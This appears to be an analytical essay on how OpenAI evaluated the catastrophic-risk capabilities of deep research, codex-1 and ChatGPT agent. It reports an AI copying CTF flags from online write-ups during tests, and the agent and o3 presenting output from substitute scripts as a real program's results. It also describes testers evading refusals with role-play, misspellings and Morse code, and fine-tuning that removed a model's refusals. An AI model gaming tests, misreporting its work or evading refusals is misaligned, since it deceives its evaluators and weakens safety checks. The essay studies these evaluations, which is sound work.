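| o3 Operator (May 2025) | Inherited from o3, after a check without published scores | Inherited from o3 | Inherited from o3 |

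The January release has the most informative record of the three, because OpenAI named the new skill, explained which tests it might affect and published the results. If OpenAI had done the same for codex-1, the skill would have been long, persistent work on code, and the relevant tests would have been those for hacking and AI research.

### How far narrow training moves the scores

All these decisions rest on the empirical assumption that a limited amount of extra training won't push a model over a threshold. OpenAI tested a demanding version of this assumption in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could download and continue training.

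Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, they first trained the model to stop refusing. Afterwards it almost never refused, and it had lost little general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking, with a terminal and a browser. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from High and that incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

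The biology version improved substantially on many tests. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. It still scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. It did about as well as o3 on outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The hacking version's gain on professional-level puzzles was small and within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitation training and ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none added more than four points.

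The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach High in either category, even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is fairly good evidence for OpenAI's decision on codex-1. If months of expert work and a large budget can't add much hacking ability to a model on purpose, a coding fine-tune seems unlikely to add a lot by accident. The biology gains are also less worrying for codex-1 than they first appear. OpenAI had already tested o3 without refusals and with browsing, so it had accounted for both in its verdict, and it didn't train codex-1 on biology or web research.

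But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches, rather than for reasons specific to security. They thought hacking practice had made little difference to its scores because it had already had a lot of general training as an agent. If so, better general agent training might raise hacking scores more than hacking practice does, and a product like Codex needs that training. A later Codex model did reach a threshold before OpenAI's general model.

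The study also covered only one model, with fairly small training sets and simple tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what more effort could achieve. Since gpt-oss started below o3, a gain that left it under the High threshold could still be enough to take a stronger parent model over that threshold.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that training an open model on harmless scientific material from a stronger model could make the open model better at harmful tasks. This weakens another part of the case for codex-1, the idea that training with a harmless purpose can't matter much. The finding applies less to codex-1, whose training was in software, than it would to a derivative made for scientists.

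Risk assessments of open-weight models are increasingly expected to include deliberate fine-tuning for harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users can fine-tune such models to perform better at harmful tasks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this kind of worst-case testing as necessary before release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a modified model could do.

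OpenAI doesn't release the weights of models like codex-1, so outsiders can't retrain them in this way. But OpenAI retrains its own models constantly, and running the same test on a parent model would give it a firmer basis for applying the parent's verdict to every derivative. OpenAI's published tests of o3 included a version trained not to refuse, but none trained to be as capable as possible in biology.

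## Choosing what to test and keeping the answers out of reach: deep research

When OpenAI released codex-1 and o3 Operator, it could build on its earlier conclusions about o3's risks. It couldn't do this for deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, because it didn't publish its safety report for o3 until April 2025.

The closest model with published risk ratings was o3-mini, a smaller and faster model in the same series. In its system card of 31 January, OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, weapons and model autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. Copying those ratings to deep research would have been wrong for cybersecurity. When OpenAI tested deep research, it rated the model Medium in all four categories, making it the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

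The missing o3 system card is only a likely reason for the tests, because OpenAI presents them as ordinary compliance with its framework and doesn't discuss inheriting a verdict. Even a finished o3 verdict might not have been enough, because the new skill, as with the hypothetical browsing fine-tune, is one that a novice could use.

### What OpenAI trained and what it tested

OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on new sets of browsing tasks. The model learned to search, click, scroll and read files, to run Python code for calculations and graphs, and to combine information from many websites into one report. Some tasks had a known correct answer, and others were open-ended and had a marking scheme. A separate reasoning model graded the responses. OpenAI also reused safety examples from o1, its previous large reasoning model, and wrote new ones about browsing.

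OpenAI ran tests in every category but was more selective about the tests within each. For o3-mini, it had listed ten biological and chemical tests, including one like Operator's, in which models used a browser for tasks such as ordering DNA. OpenAI reports no such test for deep research, which is odd for a model whose new skill is browsing. This may be because OpenAI had blocked deep research from visiting arbitrary web addresses to prevent data theft, which would have made placing an order nearly impossible.

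OpenAI tested two versions of the model. The "pre-mitigation" version, which OpenAI never released, had different final training that did not include the extra safety training. The "post-mitigation" version was used in the product. Outside testers got past some of its refusals with role-play, deliberate misspellings and Morse code.

On SecureBio's 350 multiple-choice questions about failed virology experiments, the release version with browsing scored 55% and the pre-mitigation version scored 62%. The older o1 scored 59%, so if OpenAI had tested only the release version, deep research would have looked slightly worse at virology than a model already on sale. But safety training doesn't always lower scores, since the release version did better than the pre-mitigation one on open-ended questions about faulty lab protocols.

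OpenAI also ran many of the tests both with and without browsing, which gives four combinations of model version and browsing access. On the hacking and software tests, it hand-tuned the settings and tools only for the pre-mitigation version without browsing. Comparisons between the four combinations therefore partly reflect how much effort OpenAI put into each.

OpenAI also adapted its scaffolds to the type of test, because a multiple-choice question, a long written answer and a task in a terminal each need a different set-up. The scaffold can change a score a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini solved 39% of the problems with a scaffold called Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's own editing tools, although the two runs used slightly different versions of the model. On a test that involved reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's staff, o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that this was partly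 because the model kept trying to use a tool that didn't exist.

Some of deep research's gains are hard to interpret. It solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified, 20 points more than o1, but OpenAI had tested o1 with Agentless and used its own tools for the o3 models, including deep research. A good part of the lead could have come from the difference in tools.

OpenAI ran evaluations throughout training and a final sweep before launch. The final sweep can catch abilities that the model picked up after earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) were tested. The Safety Advisory Group then looked more closely wherever a score had reached or was approaching an "indicator", the earlier counterpart of an indicative threshold.

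### Why the confidence intervals are too narrow

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so OpenAI reports confidence intervals with many of its scores. It calculates these intervals with a method called the bootstrap, illustrated below with a small invented test.

Suppose the test has ten problems and the model tries each one four times. It solves five problems every time, fails three every time, and solves each of the other two half the time. Its pass@1 score, which is its average success rate on a single attempt, is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 60%.

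For each problem, a computer draws four results at random from the four recorded ones, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. Five problems are solved in every draw and three are failed in every draw. Only the other two can change the score, so the interval runs from roughly 53% to 67%.

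This is a good estimate of what the model would score if it retook the test. But the ten problems matter only as a sample of a much larger range of tasks, and a different ten might have been harder. If the computer draws whole problems at random instead of individual attempts, the interval widens to roughly 33% to 87%.

OpenAI acknowledges that its method leaves out this variation between problems and can underestimate the uncertainty on very small test sets. It says the same can happen when a model gets only a few attempts at a problem and solves or fails all of them. For example, a model with an 80% chance of solving a problem will succeed in all of four attempts about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the bootstrap then treats its success as certain.

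Several of the test sets were small. OpenAI used 18 coding problems from its own job interviews, 87 questions on radiological and nuclear weapons, and 108 on lab protocols. Deep research scored 28% on the protocol questions, while the median PhD scientist scored 42%. If the 108 questions are treated as a random sample, the 95% margin is about 8.5 points either way, so the model still scores below the scientist. If the model had scored 36%, an interval calculated this way would have included the scientist's 42%, but OpenAI's narrower interval might not have.

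### When a model can look up the answers

Developers normally try to keep test questions and answers out of a model's training data. This isn't enough for a model that browses, because it can look up the answers during the test, which inflates its scores. OpenAI calls this browsing-based contamination, and the worst case was in the hacking tests.

These tests are capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, which come from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system such as a website or an encrypted file, and a competitor has to break in to read it. OpenAI used over 100 CTFs, sorted into high-school, college and professional levels. The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools. For the runs without browsing, OpenAI checked that every challenge was solvable offline and downloaded the software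 they required in advance, so that the model would be less likely to fail for reasons unrelated to skill.

OpenAI had chosen challenges that were publicly available, and competitors like to publish write-ups of how they solved them. In the plainest cases of contamination, deep research found a write-up of the very challenge it was working on and copied the flag from it. Other cases are harder to judge:

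- The model comes across part of a write-up, or the challenge's source code, without having looked for a solution.
- The model looks for a solution but finds only write-ups of different challenges. OpenAI doesn't count this as contamination.

Only the information the model found matters for the score, whatever it was looking for. In the first case, the model may not have intended to cheat, but it still got help that it wouldn't have with a new target. The second case looks like cheating, but the model still has to solve its own challenge.

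The scoring rule made the problem worse. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and scored the results with pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. Suppose a model can't solve a challenge but has a 10% chance of finding the flag online in each attempt. Its chance of finding the flag at least once in twelve attempts is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

By this measure, browsing seemed to help a lot. The release version went from 82% to 92% at high-school level, from 55% to 91% at college level, and from 47% to 70% at professional level. OpenAI then removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or flags. Some challenges no longer had twelve attempts left, so it reported the success rate for a single attempt instead:

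| Level | With browsing, all attempts | With browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

These figures show roughly how common contamination was. If the attempts at each level are pooled and every contaminated attempt succeeded, at least 29% of college-level attempts were contaminated, compared with about 14% at professional level and 9% at high-school level.

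After the removal, the scores with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking skills, and that contamination explained most of the apparent gain. That seems right, though the filtered scores are probably a little too low, because the model might have solved some of the removed challenges without the hint, and those attempts now get no credit. The runs without browsing don't have this problem, so they are the better measure of what the model could do alone.

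However, they are an imperfect measure of danger, because real attackers often read about known flaws and reuse published methods, and a model that does this well is more useful to them. Unlike a copied flag, a technique learned from a write-up can help against a new target.

### Three ways to keep the answers out of reach

OpenAI's first remedy is to block websites that contain the answers. It had already blocked several sites and web addresses when testing on GAIA, a public set of everyday research questions whose answers had leaked widely (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). But the testers have to find every copy, and a model that searches the web for half an hour may well find one they missed.

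OpenAI is also building classifiers, programs that check a model's attempts to estimate how much contamination raised the score. A classifier can catch a copy of the answers that nobody thought to block. But someone still has to decide whether partial write-ups and source code count as contamination, and a different rule would produce a different score.

The third remedy is to write new tests and never publish them. SecureBio's virology questions weren't online, so when browsing raised the model's score, OpenAI could conclude that the model had found useful information rather than the answers. That gain is a real increase in what the model can do for its user, so it should count toward the verdict. However, such tests are expensive to write, and outsiders can't check the questions.

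Even a private test can leak if the model taking it is online. OpenAI didn't allow browsing on the test built from its own employees' code changes, because it was worried that its internal code would end up on the internet.

For the published tests, OpenAI mostly just compared scores with and without browsing. The difference was one point on the lab-protocol questions, three points on WMDP (a large set of questions about hazardous biology), and zero on SWE-bench Verified. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't looking up answers. The comparison can't rule out that the model had seen some of the answers in training, which would raise both scores equally.

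### Medium in all four categories

The table gives the release version's results on some of the main tests. The hacking scores allow twelve attempts.

| Test | Deep research | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| College-level CTFs | 55% without browsing, 91% with | o3-mini 21% |
| Professional CTFs | 47% without browsing, 70% with | o3-mini 21% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55% with browsing | o1 59%, o3-mini 53%, GPT-4o 41% |
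| Faulty lab protocols, open-ended | 27% without browsing, 28% with | o3-mini 23% |
| WMDP biology | 87% without browsing, 90% with | o1 and o3-mini 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68% with or without browsing | o3-mini 61%, o1 48% |
| Tricking GPT-4o into using a codeword | 24% without browsing | o3-mini 62% |

OpenAI's web version of the card includes a table of High and Critical thresholds that appears to come from the April 2025 framework, but the Safety Advisory Group used the old four-level scale to judge deep research.

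The Medium rating for cybersecurity doesn't depend on how OpenAI dealt with contamination. The model reached the indicator for Medium without browsing, when it couldn't look up answers. With browsing, it fell short of the indicator for High even with every contaminated attempt included.

Deep research was rated higher than o3-mini, which was rated Low, probably more because it was built on o3 than because of its browsing training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April solved 59% of the professional challenges in twelve attempts, more than deep research solved offline, although it was a later version than the one underlying deep research and the set of challenges may have changed. If so, a rating of o3 itself would have captured most of the increase, but none existed at the time.

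OpenAI saw no significant risk to the public in releasing the model, because capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) leave out much of what makes real hacking difficult. A competitor gets one well-defined task and a hint about how to approach it, and knows that a flaw exists. Real attackers have to find flaws, combine them over a long operation, and avoid being noticed. OpenAI planned to add more challenges, write some that imitate specific attackers' techniques, and build a simulated network where a model could attempt a whole attack.

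**Biology and chemistry.** OpenAI found that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which is the definition of Medium. It also warned, as it later did in o3's card, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it expected them to cross this line soon.

The warning differs markedly in tone from o3-mini's card, published 25 days earlier. In that card, OpenAI wrote that its models didn't enable non-experts to create biological threats, because they couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skill. The scores in the table hardly explain the change, since most of the biology gains are only a few points. Deep research did beat some expert baselines. With browsing, it scored 72% on unpublished questions about tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down), compared with 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile. But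 o3-mini's pre-mitigation version had already scored 68%.

Experts who talked to the model noticed a bigger difference. Specialists from Signature Science, a biosecurity contractor, asked the pre-mitigation version to suggest new biological threats. They found that o1 was good at collecting relevant knowledge, while deep research could also connect distant sources and apply them in a new way. None of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached High, because the model never produced an answer that was both new and technically feasible. Another group of experts thought the model wouldn't fully enable the average novice.

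So the warning seems to have depended on the rapid growth in capability, which OpenAI cites, as much as on deep research's own results. It was a good forecast, since less than five months later, in the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time.

The same category covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep research scored 74% on the expert questions, the highest of any model tested, but OpenAI judged that the model couldn't meaningfully help anyone build such a weapon. Fissile material and the equipment to enrich it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide. OpenAI also noted that it had used no classified information, which limited what it could test.

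**Model autonomy.** The rating rests mainly on deep research's ability to carry out well-specified coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It did much worse at open-ended machine-learning work. In 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science contest site, it earned at least a bronze medal 11% of the time. OpenAI therefore rated the model below High.

The verdict on persuasion is the least convincing of the four. OpenAI wrote that deep research produces impressive arguments but is slow, expensive and has tight usage limits, so anyone planning a mass persuasion campaign would prefer a cheaper, faster model.

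That is probably true, but it is an argument about the product in February 2025 rather than about what the model can do. OpenAI had already announced that a faster, cheaper version running on a smaller model was coming, so a verdict based on cost and speed could not have carried over to it. Some persuasion also doesn't depend on speed, because one person can copy a single good argument thousands of times.

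OpenAI had a better argument for a Medium rating, one that doesn't depend on how much the model costs to run. Human judges compared the model's arguments with replies from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Deep research scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of human writers, about the same as earlier models and below the 95th percentile, above which OpenAI considers performance clearly superhuman.

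In the other two persuasion tests, deep research tried to talk GPT-4o into handing over money or using a secret codeword. It did poorly at the codeword game, but OpenAI ran both games without browsing because they didn't require outside information, so it never tested the model's new browsing skill in the persuasion category. A real con artist would want to research the victim first, and OpenAI warned that deep research could make it easier to assemble personal information about someone.

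OpenAI published no pre-mitigation scores for persuasion either. It reasoned that the release version didn't refuse these tasks and so already represented the model's full ability. The results for o3-mini suggest otherwise, since its pre-mitigation version won the codeword game 73% of the time and its release version 62%.

OpenAI was already rethinking its approach to persuasion, and seven weeks later it removed the category from the framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher found the removal reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. The tests of deep research confirm that it is difficult, but that alone isn't a reason to stop measuring it.

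### The 23 days between launch and card

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month and could make up to 100 queries. It published the system card on 25 February, the same day it began offering the tool to $20-a-month Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025).

The launch post originally contained no safety results. A day later OpenAI added a statement that it had tested the early version of o3 used in the product before release, had rated it Medium, and would publish a system card when Plus users got access. It repeated the promise on 7 February in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) and kept it.

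In *We're in Deep Research* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the launch a stealth release of o3. He argued that it went strongly against the spirit of OpenAI's commitments to governments, which called for publishing safety information for all significant new public releases. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI believed this applied once a model reached Plus users, free users or outside developers, but not when only Pro users had it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, complained that OpenAI's post was too vague to show whether red-teaming had even begun.

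Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI should have used deep research when it tested o3-mini, whose system card came out only two days before deep research launched. Someone trying to misuse o3-mini could now use both, and testing one model alone would miss what they could do together.

OpenAI's distinction between Pro and Plus makes some sense for persuasion, where the danger comes from scale, which a monthly limit restricts. It makes very little sense for biological weapons, where the worry is one determined person, because anybody with $200 could buy 100 long investigations a month. Mowshowitz accepted that the limits probably made the release mostly harmless, but worried about how OpenAI would behave under greater pressure.

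The public also couldn't learn the most important results from the overall rating of Medium. o3-mini had received the same rating, so it didn't show the rise in cybersecurity risk or how close the models were to High in biology. OpenAI may not have known all of this at launch. It did further testing before it widened access, and the card doesn't date the individual tests, so readers can't tell which results OpenAI had on 2 February.

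## Measuring what the new model adds: ChatGPT agent against o3

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it published test results for the new model in all three categories, usually alongside o3's results. For codex-1 and o3 Operator, it had applied its conclusions about o3.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with a risk threshold shows whether it needs safeguards, while comparing it with its parent model shows how much the extra training and tools added to its capabilities. OpenAI has to guess the size of that addition whenever it applies the parent's risk classification to the new model. Its published results for ChatGPT agent are therefore a partial check on that guess, as well as evidence about one product.

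### The model and its tools

OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as a new model in the same family as o3 but doesn't say whether it started from o3. The product combines deep research's long investigations with Operator's ability to click and type on websites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the model has a visual browser, a simpler text browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to a user's accounts, such as Gmail and GitHub. These tools all run on one virtual computer, so the model can download a file in the browser, process it in the terminal and look at the result. At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's network access mostly to downloading images and certain datasets.

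ChatGPT agent was clearly better than o3 at the work OpenAI built it for. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, it scored 68.9%, while *GPT Agent Is Standing By* gives 50% for o3 and 51.5% for deep research. On SpreadsheetBench, which tests the editing of realistic spreadsheets, it scored 35.3%, compared with 23.3% for o3.

Some of these gains came from tools. When OpenAI let ChatGPT agent edit the spreadsheet files directly, its score rose by another ten points to 45.5%, almost as much as its gain over o3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the agent had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens per answer. o3 could run Python but had no browser or terminal, and it was limited to 100,000 tokens. The source of an improvement matters for deciding which of the parent model's risk results still apply.

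### Four biology tests

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on the same four biology tests it had used for o3. For at least two of them, it used a helpful-only version of the agent with browsing switched on.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage | Also above 20% at every stage |
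| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Average 40% | Above 40% | No higher |
| ProtocolQA, on faulty lab protocols (108 questions) | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below 42% | Higher |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80% | o3 still held the top score a month later |

The long questions test whether a model can give accurate plans and practical details. OpenAI wrote them and their marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that has worked with dangerous biological agents in national security. An earlier OpenAI model marked the answers, after OpenAI had checked its marks against a biosecurity expert's. In April, OpenAI had warned that the test was close to saturation, the point at which it no longer distinguishes between models.

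The virology test had a similar problem with its human baseline. Every model OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average, so beating it did not show what ChatGPT agent had added. The two expert baselines for tacit knowledge were also too far apart to distinguish o3 from the agent, since both models scored between them.

ProtocolQA was the only test on which the agent clearly beat every other model. It did not beat the median score of the 19 PhD scientists who had answered the questions for comparison.

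OpenAI also brought back specialists from Signature Science, the contractor that had tried to design new threats with deep research. They found that the agent could summarise the published literature well but didn't significantly help them design threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. The agent didn't reach Critical, the level that now covers helping experts design such threats, in any session. OpenAI published no o3 result from the same exercise, so this result can't show whether the agent helps experts more than o3 does.

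Fixed sets of questions are badly suited to measuring what changed between o3 and the agent, although these results alone could reasonably support giving the agent o3's biology verdict. The agent was trained for long tasks that draw on many sources, while a multiple-choice question about a failed experiment often needs one piece of specialist knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counts about half of OpenAI's biorisk evaluations as benchmarks, meaning closed questions with automatic marking. Benchmarks are the only kind of evaluation that is easy to compare across models and over time, but they saturate quickly. OpenAI was still using the virology, ProtocolQA and tacit-knowledge tests for GPT-5.5 Instant.

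### Where SecureBio found a difference

Eight people from SecureBio tried a helpful-only version of the agent through ChatGPT. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit a lot from finding and analysing several sources, and about as good on tasks that benefit little. SecureBio thought this gave the model some new abilities that would help a malicious person.

The group tested by hand and could use only a few questions, so it picked "hard" ones, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and control questions, which o3 had always got right. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the agent matched o3, answering the ten control questions correctly and failing the 15 hard ones.

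The result was different on World-Class Biology. SecureBio describes this set as 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of experts have. A marking scheme lists what each answer must and must not contain. SecureBio chose ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on a thorough literature search, for instance because the answer appears in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

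Ten questions is a small sample, so chance could explain the gap. Suppose the agent was no better than o3 and had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly. The probability of exactly *k* correct answers is then C(10, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of ten.

| Correct answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
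| Probability | 19.7% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 5.0% |

A model with o3's success rate would therefore get four or more right about 5% of the time. That probability is lower if some questions are harder than others. For example, a model with a 30% chance on each of five questions and no chance on the rest would still average 1.5 correct answers, but it would get four or more right only about 3% of the time.

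This is moderately good evidence that the agent was better if o3's true success rate is 15%, but SecureBio's selection of the questions makes that rate doubtful. A question that o3 can answer 40% of the time still has a 38% chance of counting as hard, because o3 may do badly in a particular set of ten runs. Picking the questions that o3 failed therefore brings in some that it failed by chance. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the average of 1.5 came from the same runs that SecureBio used to pick the questions. If it did, the average underestimates o3's true performance on them. A model with a true success rate of 25% would get four or more right 22% of the time.

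Fresh runs of o3 would remove this problem but leave another, because two equally good models can get different questions right. The GPT-5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), published in August, reports that o3 scored 44.1% on the whole World-Class Biology set in SecureBio's testing. A second model that also scored 44% overall, but whose mistakes were unrelated to o3's, would correctly answer an average of 4.4 out of ten questions that o3 always fails, slightly more than ChatGPT agent did. It would do worse than o3 on the questions that o3 gets right, but SecureBio's ten included none of those.

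Models from the same family presumably share many of their mistakes, which makes this bias smaller. SecureBio chose the 15 hard virology questions because o3 had failed them, which should have favored the agent, but the agent failed them too. This suggests that the two models do share many mistakes. The gain on World-Class Biology therefore probably reflects better searching, since SecureBio chose those ten questions because they depend on the literature. The size of the gain is very uncertain, and OpenAI doesn't mention whether o3 could search the web in its ten runs. If it couldn't, some of the gain came from the browser rather than the new model.

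Running both ChatGPT agent and o3 on all 96 questions would have resolved most of the uncertainty. SecureBio's results in the GPT-5 system card cover the full set for GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4, but not for ChatGPT agent.

SecureBio also set the agent some practical tasks on a computer. On Fragment Design, in which a model writes code to design DNA sequences for a common laboratory method, the agent got a perfect score in nearly every run. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts averaged 0.33 out of 1 on this task. But a helpful-only version of o3, the agent's parent model, scored a perfect 1.000 in the August results, so the agent could not improve on it. On a more sensitive task, the agent was partly successful and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.

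Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours questioning the agent freely. They noticed that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. They could also combine several requests that an earlier model would have needed one at a time. Neither improvement would show up in a test of separate short questions. Both fit the finding that the agent's advantage was in gathering and combining information.

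### When the testing went wrong

The product seems to have changed during SecureBio's testing. At first, the agent ran long chains of searches, reasoning and code. Later, it answered after a single reasoning step, usually lasting about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's.

This spoiled the comparison on two unpublished tests, one on practical work with dangerous human pathogens and the other on general molecular biology. SecureBio had chosen five hard and five control questions for each. The pathogen test is probably more relevant to the High threshold, so its data would have been the most useful. OpenAI reports no repeat of either test and doesn't explain the change.

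The testers noticed the drop because they were reading the agent's work as it appeared. If a script had collected only the final answers, the drop would have looked like evidence that the agent was worse at biology than its parent. One way to guard against this is to test a fixed copy of the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use its models. SecureBio did this for GPT-5 and ran each evaluation ten times. In April 2026 it tested two identified pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with the API's filter on biological content turned off. However, an API test may leave out the browser and other tools that customers get.

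The agent also failed a task that required specialised protein-design software. It couldn't install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's. o3 had done the same after similar failures. A marker who looked only at the final answer might have given credit for this, so the raw score could have been too high. The score could also have understated the agent's skill, because the terminal's restrictions may have prevented the installation.

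*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that faults like these often make tests underestimate a model. A company may leave out a crucial tool, or the model may give up early or put its answer in the wrong format. A real user can fix these problems and try again. When the same fault affects parent and derivative equally, the comparison between them can still be valid. SecureBio's problem was worse, because the product changed only for the agent.

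### Seven experts and a group of novices

OpenAI asked seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only agent. They tried tasks of their own, some needing tools and others only knowledge, and then filled in a survey.

On knowledge tasks, the experts rated the agent about as highly as a specialist. It did worse on tasks that needed tools, partly because it gave incomplete answers and had technical glitches. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The weaker results on tool tasks are odd for a product whose main novelty was its tools, though they may be due more to the product being unfinished than to the model.

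The experts thought the agent could greatly help some users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. It might reduce days of reading to minutes. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and the judgement to spot the agent's mistakes, which were numerous enough to waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a novice who had resources and was willing to persist.

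The High threshold concerns novices, and the experts saw the largest benefit for people somewhat above novice level. They were also predicting what other people could do, which specialists find hard to judge. OpenAI had asked them to compare the agent with other models they knew but didn't publish those comparisons, which would have been the most useful part of their feedback for estimating what the agent added to o3.

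OpenAI ran one study with novices, who were contractors trained in science or engineering but not in biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes about creating a known biological threat, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. The quizzes had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, and markers gave partial credit.

| Quiz topic | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
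|---|---|---|
| Abrin (a plant toxin) | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Given the spread in these results, 0.6 corresponds to a gain of roughly 15 percentage points. OpenAI then tested whether the effect was larger than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax.

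A p-value of 0.95 means that, if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, about 95% of such studies would have found a bigger effect than this one did. It doesn't mean that the agent had a 95% chance of being useless, and the same goes for the p-value of 0.99. The result is decent evidence against a large effect, but it gives very little evidence about smaller ones. Treating the groups as independent gives a 95% interval for the abrin quiz that runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15.

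The study also can't show what the new model added to o3, because nobody took a quiz with o3. The novices used a pre-release version of the product, with its refusals and early monitoring in place, and OpenAI rightly reports the study as a test of those safeguards. A low score could mean that the model wasn't capable of helping or that it refused. This was the only biology work in the card to use novices as subjects, but OpenAI would have needed a helpful-only agent to learn much about the capability itself.

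### Hacking

OpenAI found little difference between ChatGPT agent and o3 in cybersecurity. Given twelve attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, the agent did slightly better than o3 at college level and slightly worse at high-school and professional level. OpenAI ran these tests without a browser so that the models couldn't look up solutions.

That rule gives a clean comparison of the two models, but it removes one of the tools that made ChatGPT agent a new product. The result is evidence that the extra training hadn't made the model much better at hacking. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do with all its tools, although the limits on the terminal's network access would have hindered an attacker too.

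OpenAI also repeated the two simulated network attacks it had used for o3. One network imitates a small online shop, and the other, which is easier, has only two machines. Like o3, the agent completed neither attack until OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code.

OpenAI therefore counted how many intermediate steps each model reached. In the shop, the agent found the web server's username more often than the other models, but OpenAI attributed this to guessing. On the easier network without hints, the agent got slightly further than o3 but not as far as the smaller o4-mini. With hints, it made more progress but still didn't finish.

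A score of zero on such a test is weak evidence that a model can't succeed. In July, OpenAI gave the agent 16 unaided tries at the easier network, and all of them failed. When it ran 30 for the GPT-5 card in August, the agent succeeded once. OpenAI attributes the change to the larger number of tries. That seems right, since a model with a one-in-thirty chance of success will fail all 16 tries about 58% of the time. A model with a 17% chance would still do so about 5% of the time.

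OpenAI's twelve-attempt scoring amplifies this. The score is usually estimated as the chance that twelve tries picked at random include a success. If a model succeeds once in 30 tries, that chance is 40% (12/30), so one lucky run lifts the score from 0% to 40%. Such a jump between a parent and a derivative could easily be mistaken for a new capability. Here it didn't affect the verdict, because the network was easy and the agent solved none of the other four that OpenAI was using by then.

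The agent's system card includes no hacking or autonomy tests by outside groups. METR and Pattern Labs, a security company, had tested o3 and later tested GPT-5. o3 solved 7 of Pattern Labs' 13 medium challenges and none of the four hard ones. Testing the agent on the same challenges would have provided an independent check on OpenAI's finding that it was no better than o3.

### AI research

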